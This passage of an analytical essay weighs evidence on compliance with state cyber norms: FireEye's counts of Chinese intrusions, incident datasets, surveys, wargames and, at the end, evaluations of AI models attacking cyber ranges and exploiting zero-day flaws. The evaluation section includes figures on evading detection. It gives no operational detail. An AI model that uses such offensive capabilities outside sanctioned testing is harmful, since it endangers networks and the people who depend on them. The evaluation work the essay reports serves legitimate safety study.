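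The pledge followed two and a half years of growing American pressure. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, published evidence that a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had been stealing from Western companies for years. In May 2014 American prosecutors indicted five of the unit's officers. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on people behind serious cyberattacks, and by the end of that summer newspapers reported that he was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. Shortly before the summit he called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

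Rennack and Theohary record in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* that the two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, to promote norms of state behaviour, and to hold high-level talks. The talks were to take place twice a year. Obama said he would keep sanctions available and that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" He added that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. The leaders of the G20 group of the largest economies later endorsed the same rule.

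The pledge therefore had several advantages over the UN norms. It covered one kind of act, each side knew the other was watching its behaviour, and the United States had threatened a specific penalty. If the pledge still changed nothing, there would be less reason to expect norm (f) to have much effect.

### What FireEye counted

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviews 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or in China's interests. It reports 262 network compromises (successful remote entries into a victim's network) between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and 80 elsewhere. The report gives the monthly figures only as a chart, but MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) and FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) state some of them.

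| Date | Compromises that month | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | FCW |
| Start of September 2015 | 10 | MIT Technology Review |
| May 2016 | Fewer than five | FCW |

Most of the fall came before the two presidents made their pledge. FireEye dates its start to mid-2014, more than a year earlier. The steepest drop came in the summer before the summit, according to *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report in Fortune. FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. Johnson's *China backed off from hacking U.S. companies* (2018), a McClatchy article, says the sharp drop began in September 2015, but FireEye's figures do not support that date, and Johnson himself cites a fall from 72 to fewer than 30 before the agreement.

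The monthly figures probably count intrusions in progress, because FireEye's chart refers to "active" compromises. If they counted only new break-ins, September 2013 and April 2014 alone would account for more than half of the 262. If they do count intrusions in progress, an intruder who stayed in a network for a year would appear in twelve monthly figures, and the count could fall because victims were removing intruders sooner, even if just as many were getting in.

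The figures for the last months are also the least reliable. The blog emptywheel pointed out that FireEye's numbers might rise as companies called it in to deal with hacks that had begun months or years earlier. FireEye published its count for May 2016 in June, which left victims little time to discover that they had been hacked. The figure for September 2015 is more reliable because victims had nine months to notice.

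A more basic limitation is that FireEye counted every compromise by these groups, without separating commercial theft from the military and political spying that the pledge allowed. It said that stolen data, such as navigational technology, could often serve either purpose. After the summit it still saw 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In several of the cases it described, the intruders had installed a back door or collected passwords, but FireEye had not seen them take anything. Its analyst Laura Galante told Reuters that two American victims had government contracts, so the hackers may have been after information that the pledge still allowed them to take.

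FireEye reported a decline in Chinese hacking even though, as a seller of security services, it had an interest in making hackers look busy. According to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*, the company cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, and its executives partly blamed the drop in Chinese activity. FireEye did have an interest in how the decline was explained, because it listed public exposure of Chinese hacking, including by its own subsidiary, among the causes. But the directors of the National Security Agency and the CIA also said in 2016 that attacks from China had declined, so the decline was probably real, whatever its exact size.

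### Why the intrusions fell

The indictments fit the timing best, since prosecutors announced them in May 2014 and the decline began in the middle of that year. Many people in Washington had doubted that charging officers who would never appear in an American court would achieve anything. Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's founder and by then FireEye's chief executive, thought the indictments had contributed, along with the embarrassment caused by his company's 2013 report. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline but could explain why it became so steep in the summer of 2015.

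China's military reorganisation is harder to date. On 31 December 2015, Xi created the Strategic Support Force, which brought the PLA's cyber units together. The count had already fallen by more than four-fifths by then, but his campaign against corruption in the army had begun much earlier. According to the American indictment, a state-owned company had hired the PLA unit to build it a "secret" database of corporate intelligence. If officers were selling stolen secrets on the side, Xi had his own reasons to stop them, and he would have given up little by making a promise to Obama. James Lewis told MIT Technology Review in October 2016 that China was complying with the agreement because it wanted to modernise the PLA and reduce corruption.

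Chinese hackers may also have become harder to detect. Greg Austin, who wrote a book on Chinese cyber policy, thought they had moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage, in which they took everything and sorted it later, to more precise theft. This could lower the count without any change in what China was willing to steal, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If, for example, FireEye saw 70 of 100 intrusions in progress in April 2014, and 100 were still in progress in May 2016, it must have been seeing fewer than five of them by then. Such a large drop in detection would be hard to explain when FireEye had the same kind of clients and better tools. But if activity had fallen by half, a detection rate of just under 10 per cent would give the same result, so better concealment could account for a good part of the decline.

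Some of the hackers had shifted to targets in other countries. Reuters reported that FireEye, CrowdStrike and the Russian company Kaspersky had seen more Chinese spying on targets in Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. These operations were mainly political and military, and the pledge did not cover them. FireEye's customers were concentrated in the countries the hackers were leaving, so its count probably exaggerates any worldwide decline.

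The evidence suggests that American pressure and Xi's reforms reduced the hacking and made the pledge possible. Daniel McWhorter, FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, said the agreement was feasible for China because China had already changed direction. Governments often promise what they have already decided to do, so a researcher who began counting incidents in September 2015 would have given the pledge too much credit. The pledge may still have helped prolong the decline, because it gave American officials a standard to cite in the regular talks. One official said the Americans told their Chinese counterparts at every meeting that they were watching.

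### When the theft resumed

By 2018, American companies were again reporting intrusions. Johnson quotes CrowdStrike's co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, as saying that the trend was up, and cites a FireEye analyst who had seen dormant groups re-emerge in the preceding months. The US Trade Representative reported in March that Chinese cyber espionage against American companies "persists and continues to evolve". The report said that a Chinese state-owned oil company had asked the intelligence services for information about American shale gas technology. If the services obtained it by hacking, that would be very close to what the pledge forbade.

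Lewis now gives a harsher account than he did in 2016. In his RUSI commentary, he writes that the agreement "collapsed after a few months", when Chinese state and private hackers resumed commercial espionage and the United States did not object. That timing is hard to reconcile with FireEye's count for May 2016, eight months after the summit, or with Lewis's own remark that October. Johnson describes a hiatus of several years. Lewis may be relying on breaches that came to light later, or he may remember the events as closer together than they were. The American trade report was also a kind of objection, though it came late.

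Lewis's explanation of the collapse is more persuasive than his date for it. Both governments accepted spying on companies for reasons of national security, but according to Lewis the Chinese side argued that national security also justified stealing purely commercial technology to build up Chinese industry. On that reading, China could take almost any trade secret and claim to have kept its promise. He adds that Beijing was unable or unwilling to control private thieves. Limiting the purpose of spying had made the pledge acceptable to two governments that both spied, but it also left the pledge open to this dispute.

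The revival offers some evidence about what caused the earlier decline. Priscilla Moriuchi, a former American intelligence official, told Johnson that it may have followed the completion of the PLA's reorganisation, which would fit with the reorganisation having caused a temporary lull. But President Trump had also threatened tariffs on Chinese goods, so China had less to gain from American goodwill than in 2015. The sources agree that the restraint didn't last, but they don't establish whether it depended on the pledge, on fear of sanctions, or on the PLA being busy with its reorganisation.

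### What the incident datasets count

The pledge was about theft, whereas norm (f) is about damage to critical infrastructure. To count cases of such damage, researchers have to rely on public datasets of cyber incidents, which differ in what they include.

| Dataset | Unit | What it includes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) | An incident | Incidents that affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system; foiled attacks only if the intruder got in | 2000–2024 in version 1.3, with daily additions since |
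| Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset | An incident between two rival states | Operations by or for a state against a rival | 2000–2020 in version 2.0 |
| Council on Foreign Relations tracker | An operation or a hacking group | Publicly known operations believed to be state-sponsored | From 2005 |

These choices affect the totals. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* counts an operation against five countries once in its main file but can count it five times in the file organised by pairs of states. The Council on Foreign Relations has a single entry, *PLA Unit 61398*, for a unit linked to a wide range of operations. The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and colleagues, is the most selective. It leaves out criminals acting for themselves, which suits a test of state conduct, but it also leaves out attacks by states on countries with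 which they have no established rivalry. Version 2.0 ends before the invasion of Ukraine and the attack on Poland.

EuRepoC records incidents caused by criminals and hacktivists as well as by states. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) uses it to show that incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the European Union fell from 115 in 2024 to 87 in 2025. This is the most recent sign of a decline, but weak evidence that states were following norm (f). Many of the incidents were ransomware attacks or thefts of data, and for many others nobody had publicly established who was responsible. Among operations attributed to actors of Russian origin, the share with a disruptive element rose from 55 per cent to more than 69 per cent.

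Even the direction of the trend depends on whether one counts operations or victims. Between 2024 and 2025, the total number of operations against EU targets fell from 211 to 179, but the number of organisations affected rose from 357 to 388, partly because attackers were breaking into suppliers with many customers. One attack on a Swedish data company reached about 200 municipalities and regions.

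Mraz reports more than 420 million attacks on the world's critical infrastructure in a year. The gap between this figure and EuRepoC's 87 is far too large for geography to explain. Mraz's total presumably includes automated attempts that firewalls blocked, which EuRepoC excludes. He also reports that nearly 40 per cent of state cyber operations in 2025 targeted critical sectors. His list of critical sectors includes education, government and information technology, so the percentage includes much ordinary espionage that norm (f) doesn't forbid.

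EuRepoC categorizes both the victims and those responsible, so a researcher could select the state-linked attacks on infrastructure and compare the years before and after 2015. But the project began only in the 2020s. Its software now searches for new incidents every day, while its staff had to reconstruct the earlier years from surviving sources, so the comparison would partly measure the difference between the two methods.

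Successive editions of EuRepoC's dataset show how much data collection can affect the incident count. In April 2023, EuRepoC (2023) listed 1,643 incidents since 2000, or about 70 a year. About a year later, EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024) listed 2,889. If all 1,246 additions had been new attacks, the annual rate would have been more than seventeen times the earlier average. It is much more likely that EuRepoC had become better at finding incidents, both recent and old.

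### How a count can rise while conduct stays the same

Suppose there are 100 attacks each year, and victims detect 20 per cent of them in the first year and 40 per cent in the second. The recorded number doubles from 20 to 40, although the attackers have not changed their behaviour. To measure compliance with a norm about states, investigators must also link each attack to a government. If they manage this for a quarter of the detected attacks in the first year and half in the second, the number linked to governments rises from 5 to 20.

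| | Attacks | Detected | Linked to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Second year, same conduct | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Second year, half as many attacks | 50 | 20 | 10 |

In the second row, recorded state attacks quadruple even though conduct does not change. In the third, a norm halves the actual number of attacks, but recorded attacks still double. A critic who saw only the last column would conclude that the norm had failed.

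The invented percentages exaggerate how fast detection improves, but it has plausibly improved since 2015, because governments and companies have invested heavily in it. Western governments have also become more willing to accuse others publicly. The norms may have contributed to this by giving governments a standard to cite and therefore a reason to publish. Recorded violations can therefore increase even when a norm is working.

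Incident counts can also be too low. Attackers can become harder to detect, as some Chinese groups apparently did. Accusations also come late, so the most recent years look better at first than they were. Germany did not officially attribute the August 2024 intrusion into its air traffic control company to a Russian state group until 2025. Bendiek and her colleagues wrote in February 2026 that defenders had thwarted the attack on Poland's energy sector, but six months later CERT Polska disclosed that the attackers had shut down a turbine.

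The datasets also depend on where researchers look. A member of the EuRepoC team wrote in Lawfare that Europe relied too much on cyber research based in, and focused on, the United States. American companies mostly protect Western customers and are less likely to discover, or to publicise, operations by their own government. If known attacks on Western countries fall, attacks may have fallen worldwide, or attackers may have moved to victims whose networks fewer researchers watch.

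### Explaining attacks that did not happen

Reporting bias matters less for highly destructive attacks, because a long blackout is difficult to hide even if its cause is not obvious. Such attacks have been rare. EuRepoC rated only 11 of the 179 operations against EU targets in 2025 at the top levels of its intensity scale, which accounts for data theft as well as disruption, down from 18 the year before. Destructive attacks were also rare before 2015, so the UN norms cannot fully explain their rarity since.

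Deterrence may also explain the restraint. A government may avoid blacking out an American city because it expects the United States to retaliate, possibly with missiles. It would expect this even without the norms. If so, attackers should be bolder against countries that cannot hit back hard. The attacks on Ukraine are consistent with this, though Russia's war there gave it other motives.

Cyberattacks may also be of limited use to armed forces. Nye cites Valeriano and Maness's finding that political and military leaders who had a choice in wartime have on several occasions preferred kinetic weapons, such as bombs and missiles, because they are more predictable. A commander can see from a photograph whether a bomb has destroyed a substation. Malware is harder to rely on because its effect depends so heavily on the target. A state that holds back because cyberattacks are unreliable may stop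 holding back if they improve.

Some governments may be saving their access for later. Mraz reports that certain state-sponsored operations have shifted towards prepositioning in other countries' infrastructure. An intruder who causes a blackout reveals the intrusion and will probably lose access, so it makes sense to wait for a crisis that is worth the loss. If governments are waiting, a quiet decade is weak evidence of what would happen in a conflict such as a war over Taiwan.

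These explanations make somewhat different predictions. If the norms are responsible, attackers should spare protected targets more often than unprotected ones of equal value, even when the victim is weak. But targets of equal value are hard to find. A hospital is protected, but disabling it also brings little military benefit and a lot of outrage, so all the explanations predict that states will usually leave it alone.

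It is also hard to tell whether a norm is working by counting rare events. Suppose that, without any norm, the world would suffer one highly destructive attack every two years on average, at random times. We would expect five in a decade, but there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of two or fewer, so a decade with only two would not be strong evidence that anything had changed. Even if a norm halved the rate, detecting the change would take several decades of counting, and by then the technology, the governments and the methods of detection would all be different.

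## Self-reports, survey experiments and wargames

When destructive attacks are too rare to count, researchers can instead ask governments to report how they carry out the norms, ask members of the public how they would want their country to respond to an attack, and have players act out a crisis in a wargame.

### What governments report

The UN's main questionnaire on the subject comes from its disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. It has governments list the measures they have taken and the obstacles they have met on international law, the norms, confidence-building and help for poorer states. Governments choose whether to publish their answers, and UNIDIR promises in its *National Survey of Implementation* (2022) not to edit them. At least as many states have therefore taken part as have published answers, and readers have to take each government's word for what it has done.

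Kastelic reports that South Korea and Ghana said the survey had helped them make policy. Russia and Iran opposed tools of this kind, and the second working group's final report did not mention the survey by name. The Voluntary Checklist of Practical Actions, which the group's chair drafted at the members' request, suggests steps for carrying out each norm. The United States, Russia and Egypt had reservations about it, and Cuba and Iran opposed it. The group "took note" of the checklist and left the Global Mechanism to finish it. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, also has a checklist, which Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand promoted at the UN. Outsiders can learn which governments have carried out the steps only if those governments publish their completed checklists.

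Participation is easier to measure for the Points of Contact Directory, a list of officials whom other governments can reach after a cyber incident. When the directory opened on 9 May 2024, 92 states had nominated someone (Dominioni, *Confidence-building measures*, 2026). By October 2025 more than 120 had joined (UNIDIR, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025), or over 60 per cent of the UN's members.

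The UN tests the directory by emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. A reply shows that somebody reads the messages, but not whether that official could get an answer from an intelligence service during a crisis or would be allowed to pass it on. Argentina told the Global Mechanism in July 2026 that the directory's success would depend on states trusting it enough to use it, as well as on these tests, according to the UN's automatic transcript. At the same meeting, Tonga said that existing relationships had brought it rapid help after the attack on its health system and had led to a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. It was still working to complete and update its own directory entry.

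### Why the forms say little about restraint

Most of the eleven norms ask a state to protect its own systems or cooperate with others, so a questionnaire based on the list will mostly cover those activities. They are also easier to document than restraint. A government can attach a cybersecurity law or the name of a contact, but it has no document to show that it did not attack a foreign power station. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) finds the same bias in regional schemes. Measures that call for a concrete product, such as naming a contact, are easier to monitor, while information on many of the others is hard to find or not public.

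Restraint is also a sensitive subject, because an honest answer about norm (f) would require a government to describe its own secret operations. A few states in the second working group proposed more openness about cyber capabilities, but Dominioni records that nobody else supported the idea. States as different as Russia and Britain objected to using the directory to judge how other states behave.

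Russia's example shows that a good self-report can be poor evidence of a state's conduct. Russia gave the working group a review of how far its legislation complied with the UN norms, and UNIDIR credits it with paying for a 2025 event on improving the directory. Even if the FSB did attack Poland's energy sector in December 2025, the review could still be accurate, because it covered legislation.

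In a self-report, a government could still say who reviews its operations against norm (f), as the 2021 guidance suggests, and whether that person can stop an operation, without describing any of the operations. That would come close to reporting restraint. It would not prove that the reviewer had ever refused an operation, but a state with no reviewer could hardly claim to be applying norm (f) with care.

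### The gap in the infrastructure norms

In July 2025 Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, a Berlin think tank, told the working group that there was a "huge gap in the implementation" of the norms on critical infrastructure. According to the UN's automatic transcript, he said that half the countries in the room had not designated their critical sectors, which made norms (f), (g) and (h) difficult to implement.

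For *Mapping the World's Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2023), Laumann, Pericàs Riera and Weber searched the laws, security strategies and ministry websites of the 193 UN members and Taiwan for an official list of critical sectors, and found one for 100 of them.

| Region | Countries | With a published list |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 44 | 42 |
| North America (US and Canada) | 2 | 2 |
| Asia | 47 | 23 |
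| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 14 |
| Oceania | 14 | 4 |
| Africa | 54 | 15 |

The study's evidence collection ended in November 2023, so its figures were more than a year and a half old when Weber used them. The study also acknowledges that it may have missed some lists. It would count a government with a secret list as having none, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller than half.

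The regional pattern suggests that money and staff explain much of it. The researchers think many countries lack the resources to regulate critical infrastructure, and that the EU has pushed its members to regulate theirs.

The study is good evidence about norm (g), under which a state should protect its own infrastructure, because a government that has not decided what is critical will struggle to protect it. It is much weaker evidence about norm (f), because a state can leave foreign hospitals alone without having listed its own, and an attacker does not need a list to know that a power station matters. Of the 100 countries with lists, 96 include energy, the sector affected by the blackout in Ukraine and the attack on Poland, while 76 include water and 51 include food. Russia's list covers companies and sole traders that own information systems, which on a literal reading would bring a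 large part of its economy under norm (f).

The United States and Russia both meet the study's criterion, though rivals accuse both of aggressive conduct. Many of the countries without a list are poor states that nobody has accused of attacking anyone. A ranking of states by this measure could therefore be almost the reverse of a ranking by restraint.

### What the public would want to do

Unlike incident counts, survey experiments let researchers compare randomly assigned groups. Each group reads a slightly different version of a story and answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in the answers is probably due to the difference between the stories.

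Kreps and Schneider (2019), in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, tested whether Americans judge an attack by its effects or its means. Respondents were considerably less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought it was about as serious as an attack by other means. American policymakers had often assumed that effects were what mattered, so that a cyberattack as destructive as a bomb would justify a similar response.

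A milder response to cyberattacks is reassuring for anyone who worries that one could start a war, but it is a problem for a conduct rule because states have less to fear from breaking it.

The reluctance weakens when a cyberattack kills people. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2022) showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained the effect better than fear did. Norm (f) has a much lower threshold, since an attack can breach it without killing anyone. The attack on Poland's energy sector killed nobody, so on this evidence it would create little public demand for a military response even if it breached the norm.

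Doubt about who was responsible also seems to reduce support for retaliation. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) argues that people hesitate to retaliate for cyberattacks largely because the attacks are covert, and that covert attacks with ordinary weapons make them similarly hesitant. If this is right, better attribution would make voters, as well as allies, more willing to support a response.

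None of these experiments varied whether the attack broke a UN norm, and no published study appears to isolate the effect of the norms. Researchers could test this fairly easily by describing the same blackout to two groups and telling only one that the attacker's government had endorsed a UN norm against such attacks. With 1,000 people in each group and about 40 per cent in favour of retaliation, a difference of a little over four percentage points would be hard to explain by chance. But it would need careful interpretation, because people who learn that a norm exists may also infer that the attack was unusually serious or that other countries would support a response.

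Research on nuclear weapons shows how to separate the effect of a norm from other reasons for restraint. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on the same target, and varied how likely each was to succeed. Support for the nuclear strike rose when it had a clear military advantage, which suggests that much of the public's usual opposition comes from doubts about whether nuclear weapons are useful or necessary. If the nuclear taboo has such a weak influence on the public after seven decades, few voters are likely to have absorbed the eleven cyber norms proposed by a UN expert group.

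However, officials rather than voters order cyber operations. These officials have secret intelligence, allies to consult and careers to protect, and they usually decide without public debate. We can learn something from voter surveys about the political pressure on a government after an attack becomes public, but very little about how a government chooses its own targets, because the public doesn't hear about most operations beforehand and may never hear about them.

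### What players do in a crisis

Wargames are closer to real decisions than surveys are, because players have to agree on a plan and defend it to one another. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a game in which 580 players worked in teams as the leaders of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another. Some teams had a cyber exploit against the rival's nuclear command and control, the systems leaders use to order a nuclear launch. Some learned that their own systems were vulnerable, some faced both conditions, and some faced neither.

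Teams that knew they had a vulnerability did not rush to use their nuclear weapons before they lost them, although some theorists had feared they would. Teams with an exploit posed the greater danger, because their confidence in it encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. A secondary danger was that vulnerable teams might let subordinates or automatic systems launch weapons if the leaders were cut off.

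The result supports one of the rival explanations for why destructive attacks are rare, that commanders do not trust cyber weapons to work. Players were less cautious when the game gave them a weapon they could trust. Real commanders have more reason for doubt than the players did, but the finding suggests that leaders could show less restraint if cyber tools became more reliable, or merely seemed so to them, even if the norms did not change.

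Players decided as teams, so the effective sample is smaller than the 580 players. With five players to a team, there would be 116 teams, or 58 with an exploit and 58 without if they were split evenly. The two groups' behaviour would then have to differ by about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A game of this size can detect a large effect but could easily miss a modest one, and a voluntary norm is likely to have a modest effect.

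The game also does not show whether leaders would spare civilian infrastructure, because the exploit it offered targeted nuclear command. Earlier games at the US Naval War College are more useful on that question. Schneider's *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017) reviews six of them, held between 2011 and 2016 with officials and military officers among the players. In five of the six, players launched offensive cyber operations only after conventional fighting had begun. They held back mainly because they feared escalation, not knowing how the other side would interpret a cyberattack.

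Most of these games took place before the UN adopted the eleven norms in 2015, so the norms cannot explain most of the restraint. Officials were already reluctant to begin a conflict with a cyberattack. A norm might reinforce that reluctance by giving cautious officials another argument for restraint, but researchers would have to run some games with the norm and some without it to test this.

Players also behave differently from governments in ways that are hard to correct for. Nobody dies when a player orders a blackout, so players may be bolder than real leaders. Or they may be more cautious, if they think colleagues and researchers are judging them. A game also compresses a crisis into hours, and one that opens with the crisis already under way leaves out the peacetime decision to preposition.

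## Tests of AI cyber capability: is there now a metric?

Some players in the nuclear wargame could trust their exploit to work because the designers had written it into the scenario. The owner of an AI model can test the model's ability by having it attack a practice network as often as the budget allows. The measurement argument for conduct rules assumes that nobody can test a cyber capability this way before choosing a target.

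A model is easier to measure than an exploit, partly because testing doesn't use the model up. A patch also disables an exploit, whereas a model that can find flaws can look for others. When OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026, Astra found and used two unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company is reporting both flaws to V8's maintainers. Their repairs will disable those two exploits, but Astra will be just as good at finding other flaws.

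### Finishing a simulated attack

The most direct test is whether a model can complete an attack on a cyber range. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether the model could break in from outside.

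In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The May results in the table come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The July results come from a test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that AISI ran jointly with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

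| Reported | Model | Attempts finished | True rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Under 1% to 45% |
| July 2026 | The two strongest closed models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 26% to 88% and 35% to 93% |

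Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's completion rate, as the last column shows. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April, so its true rate might have been anywhere from about 7 to about 65 per cent. The lower end is the rate at which a model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5 per cent of sets of ten attempts, and the upper end is the rate at which it would succeed three times or fewer in only 2.5 per cent of sets.

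The later version had 6 successes to the earlier version's 3, but chance could explain the difference. If both versions had the same true success rate of 45 per cent, their results would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

More attempts would fix this fairly cheaply. A full run on the range uses up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that this cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A hundred runs would cost about $8,500, and would be enough to estimate the completion rate to within about ten percentage points.

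It is harder to stop the range from becoming too easy. By July, only three months after a model first finished it, the strongest American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average. AISI says that ranges without defences will soon fail to distinguish between the best models, and it is building harder ones.

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", is closer to the infrastructure that norm (f) protects. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

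### The length of task a model can do

AISI also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. AISI tests the model on a suite of short hacking problems and defines each task's length as the time a human expert would need for it. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From the model's results, AISI estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes.

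In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A study by the firm Lyptus Research, using a 50 per cent success rate, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

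These estimates all show fast growth, but they differ too much to base a treaty on. Starting from two hours, the horizon would reach about 45 hours in three years if it doubled every 8 months, and about 400 if it doubled every 4.7 months. A cap of 100 hours would still restrict nobody after three years at the slower rate, but at the faster rate the best models would have passed it well before then.

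The horizon also depends on how many tokens the tester allows. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million increased the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in May, took 12 hours.

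The larger budget also made the trend for the past year's models about 60 per cent steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4 months to 2.5. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI therefore wants evaluators to publish a curve of performance at each budget instead of a single score. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures time horizons for software work, likewise argues that a metric must account for spending when extra spending greatly improves the result.

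This is a problem for a treaty because, unlike a missile's range, an AI system's measured capability can increase sevenfold when its user spends more on running it. If two states agreed on a cap and tested compliance at 2.5 million tokens, either could pass the test and then use twenty times as many tokens in an operation.

CAISI's scale is the nearest thing to a unit of cyber capability. It combines results from many tests using a method similar to the scoring of school examinations in which harder questions count for more. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would have about a 91 per cent chance if it were 400 points stronger. But the scale compares models only on the tasks the testers chose, and it is not tied to any measure of harm, such as hours without power. Kimi K3's score comes from a single set of 41 tasks,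 all about flaws in V8.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Some developers set thresholds for their own models. OpenAI has two for cyber security, called High and Critical. A model can reach High by developing working zero-day exploits for remote use against well-defended systems, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*. It reaches Critical if it can do this without human help for "many hardened real-world critical systems", where "hardened" means given extra protection. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

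On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). On 1 September it decided that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the set of 41 V8 tasks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both by combining previously unknown flaws.

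The threshold contains no number, so a perfect score could not settle whether Astra had met it. OpenAI had to judge whether the systems were hardened enough and whether there were "many" of them. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the hardest category and did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened", so both could be right. Two governments with opposing interests would probably dispute such a difference.

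OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, strengthened its safeguards and released the model on 3 September, initially reserving the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. The company thus uses a measure of capability to decide which rules of conduct apply to it, but remains free to build and keep a model that crosses the threshold.

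### What the scores leave out

AISI's ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and their designers built a route to the goal into each one. This could distort comparisons between models as well as absolute scores. In a smaller set of tests by Irregular, Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded 94 and 85 per cent of the time, respectively. But the two were almost equal at evading detection, at 52 and 51 per cent. The set had only 22 challenges, so the result is tentative. If models are improving faster at breaking in than at evading detection, though, a range without defenders will exaggerate their progress against a defended network.

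AISI's April evaluation of Mythos Preview describes no test in a hardened, actively defended environment. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a study for the think tank Carnegie Europe, states that AISI found the model struggling in such an environment. AISI said only that, because its ranges lacked defenders, it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

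To test whether its model could black out a particular rival's power grid, a state might have to build a replica of that rival's equipment, as Stuxnet's makers did for the centrifuges. The score would apply only to that equipment.

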